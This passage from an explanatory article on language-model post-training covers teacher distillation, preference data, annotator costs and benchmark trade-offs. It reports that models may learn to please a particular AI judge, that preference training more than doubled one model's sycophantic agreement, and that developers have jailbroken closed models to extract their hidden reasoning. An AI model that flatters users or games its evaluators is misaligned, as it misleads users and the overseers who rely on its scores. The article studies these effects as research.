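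Longer training also lowered a score from a different judge. The 32B reasoning model scored 78.6 on AlpacaEval after DPO, 74.2 after reinforcement learning, and 69.1 after about three times as many reinforcement learning steps. During that last stretch, it improved greatly at following instructions and at mathematics. The model could have learned to produce answers that Qwen scores highly rather than ones that AlpacaEval's judge does. The drop could also be a side effect of training on other tasks, since only about a fifth of the prompts were general chat. Human ratings of the answers at each stage would help distinguish these explanations.

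### Limits on using proprietary teachers

Developers have moved to open-weight teachers partly because of the terms on which companies sell access to their models. Wang and colleagues say that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of datasets labeled by GPT-4. They also wanted to avoid GPT-4's preference for its own answers. When they reused conversations with ChatGPT, they replaced its earlier replies with other models' replies. They signed an agreement that let them publish answers from two Mistral models.

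Reasoning models added a technical obstacle, because developers want the teacher's worked reasoning as well as its final answer, and Lambert says companies with closed models stopped returning the reasoning. Some developers have tried to recover it by *jailbreaking* a model, or tricking it into breaking its rules, a practice Lambert calls controversial. With an open-weight teacher, they can get all the reasoning, along with the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs.

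Many of the strongest open-weight teacher models are Chinese, which introduces its own biases. The Olmo 3 developers removed training examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values or contained too many Chinese characters. Such filters do little to prevent subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from data that appears unrelated to them.

The dispute over distillation also makes a teacher's independence harder to judge. According to Lambert, people who talk about distillation in 2026 often mean the claim that Chinese models learned from GPT or Claude. If a particular teacher did learn from GPT or Claude, its students may share tendencies with those models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding an intermediate teacher hardly reduced preference leakage. A developer who picks an open teacher to avoid GPT's influence therefore needs to know what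 that teacher learned from.

### Human preference data as a trade secret

According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The published recipes strongly support his claim about fine-tuning. Tülu 3's developers generally kept human-written answers, including those in OpenAssistant, a dataset made by volunteers. A year later, the Olmo 3 team reused prompts from OpenAssistant but had DeepSeek R1 write the answers for its reasoning model.

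The recipes use different sources of preference data. Ai2's DPO data uses AI labels and a fixed rule, while Lambert says NVIDIA has combined human preferences with AI feedback for several models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the last stage of that model's training is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

NVIDIA's human data is more expensive and more carefully controlled than the crowdsourced labels of 2022. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Those comparing science answers needed a relevant degree, and those comparing code needed work experience. Annotators could search the web but not use language models. With at least three labels per pair, at a dollar or more per label, the dataset's 40,476 pairs would have cost at least $120,000.

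The published agreement between these annotators, a weighted κ of 0.89, is not comparable with the much lower figures in earlier studies, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed best for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. Two companies recruited the annotators, and one company's annotators gave strong verdicts much more often than the other's. The difference could come from how each company trains its staff or from the different kinds of prompts they worked on.

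Reward models trained on this data scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier reward models, but AI judges have since scored much higher. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.88 in Norman and colleagues' tests, which corresponds to about 94%. If human comparisons still have an advantage, it is therefore more likely to be in questions of taste or specialist judgement that JudgeBench doesn't cover.

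The evidence about the leading laboratories is indirect. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, although they had the strongest models. The companies presumably found the labels useful, but this doesn't show that the specialists' preferences train the models, because specialists can also write difficult problems or check test answers. Lambert himself suggests that the advantage may lie partly in a company's prompts or in signals it collects from its users. OpenAI, for example, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better.

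Secrecy makes these explanations hard to test. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away. Such contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, and companies rarely release their instructions to annotators. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether annotators followed their instructions or whether the finished model reflects them.

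Even open recipes are incomplete. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promises to release only the data it has the right to redistribute. The Nemotron 3 Ultra report does not name the model that produced the examples for its office-work teacher, calling it only "a strong model".

### Benchmark gains and human values

A recipe can raise the scores its developers care about while making the model worse in other ways. In Tülu 3, DPO raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5 but lowered its average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 87.2. The 70B model showed the same pattern. Safety may have dropped because GPT-4o had rated the answers on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, none of which directly covers harm.

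*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the Olmo 3 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which Olmo 3's main benchmarks didn't measure, more than doubled during preference training (DPO) and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The rule that favours the larger model's answer can therefore teach sycophancy even though no judge rewarded it.

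Olmo 3's developers caught one problem by reading the answers themselves. Limiting the difference in length between the two answers in each preference pair lowered the model's scores on some mathematics tests, but in informal comparisons the staff almost always preferred the model with shorter answers. They chose it despite the lower scores, and after reinforcement learning it also did better on the benchmarks.
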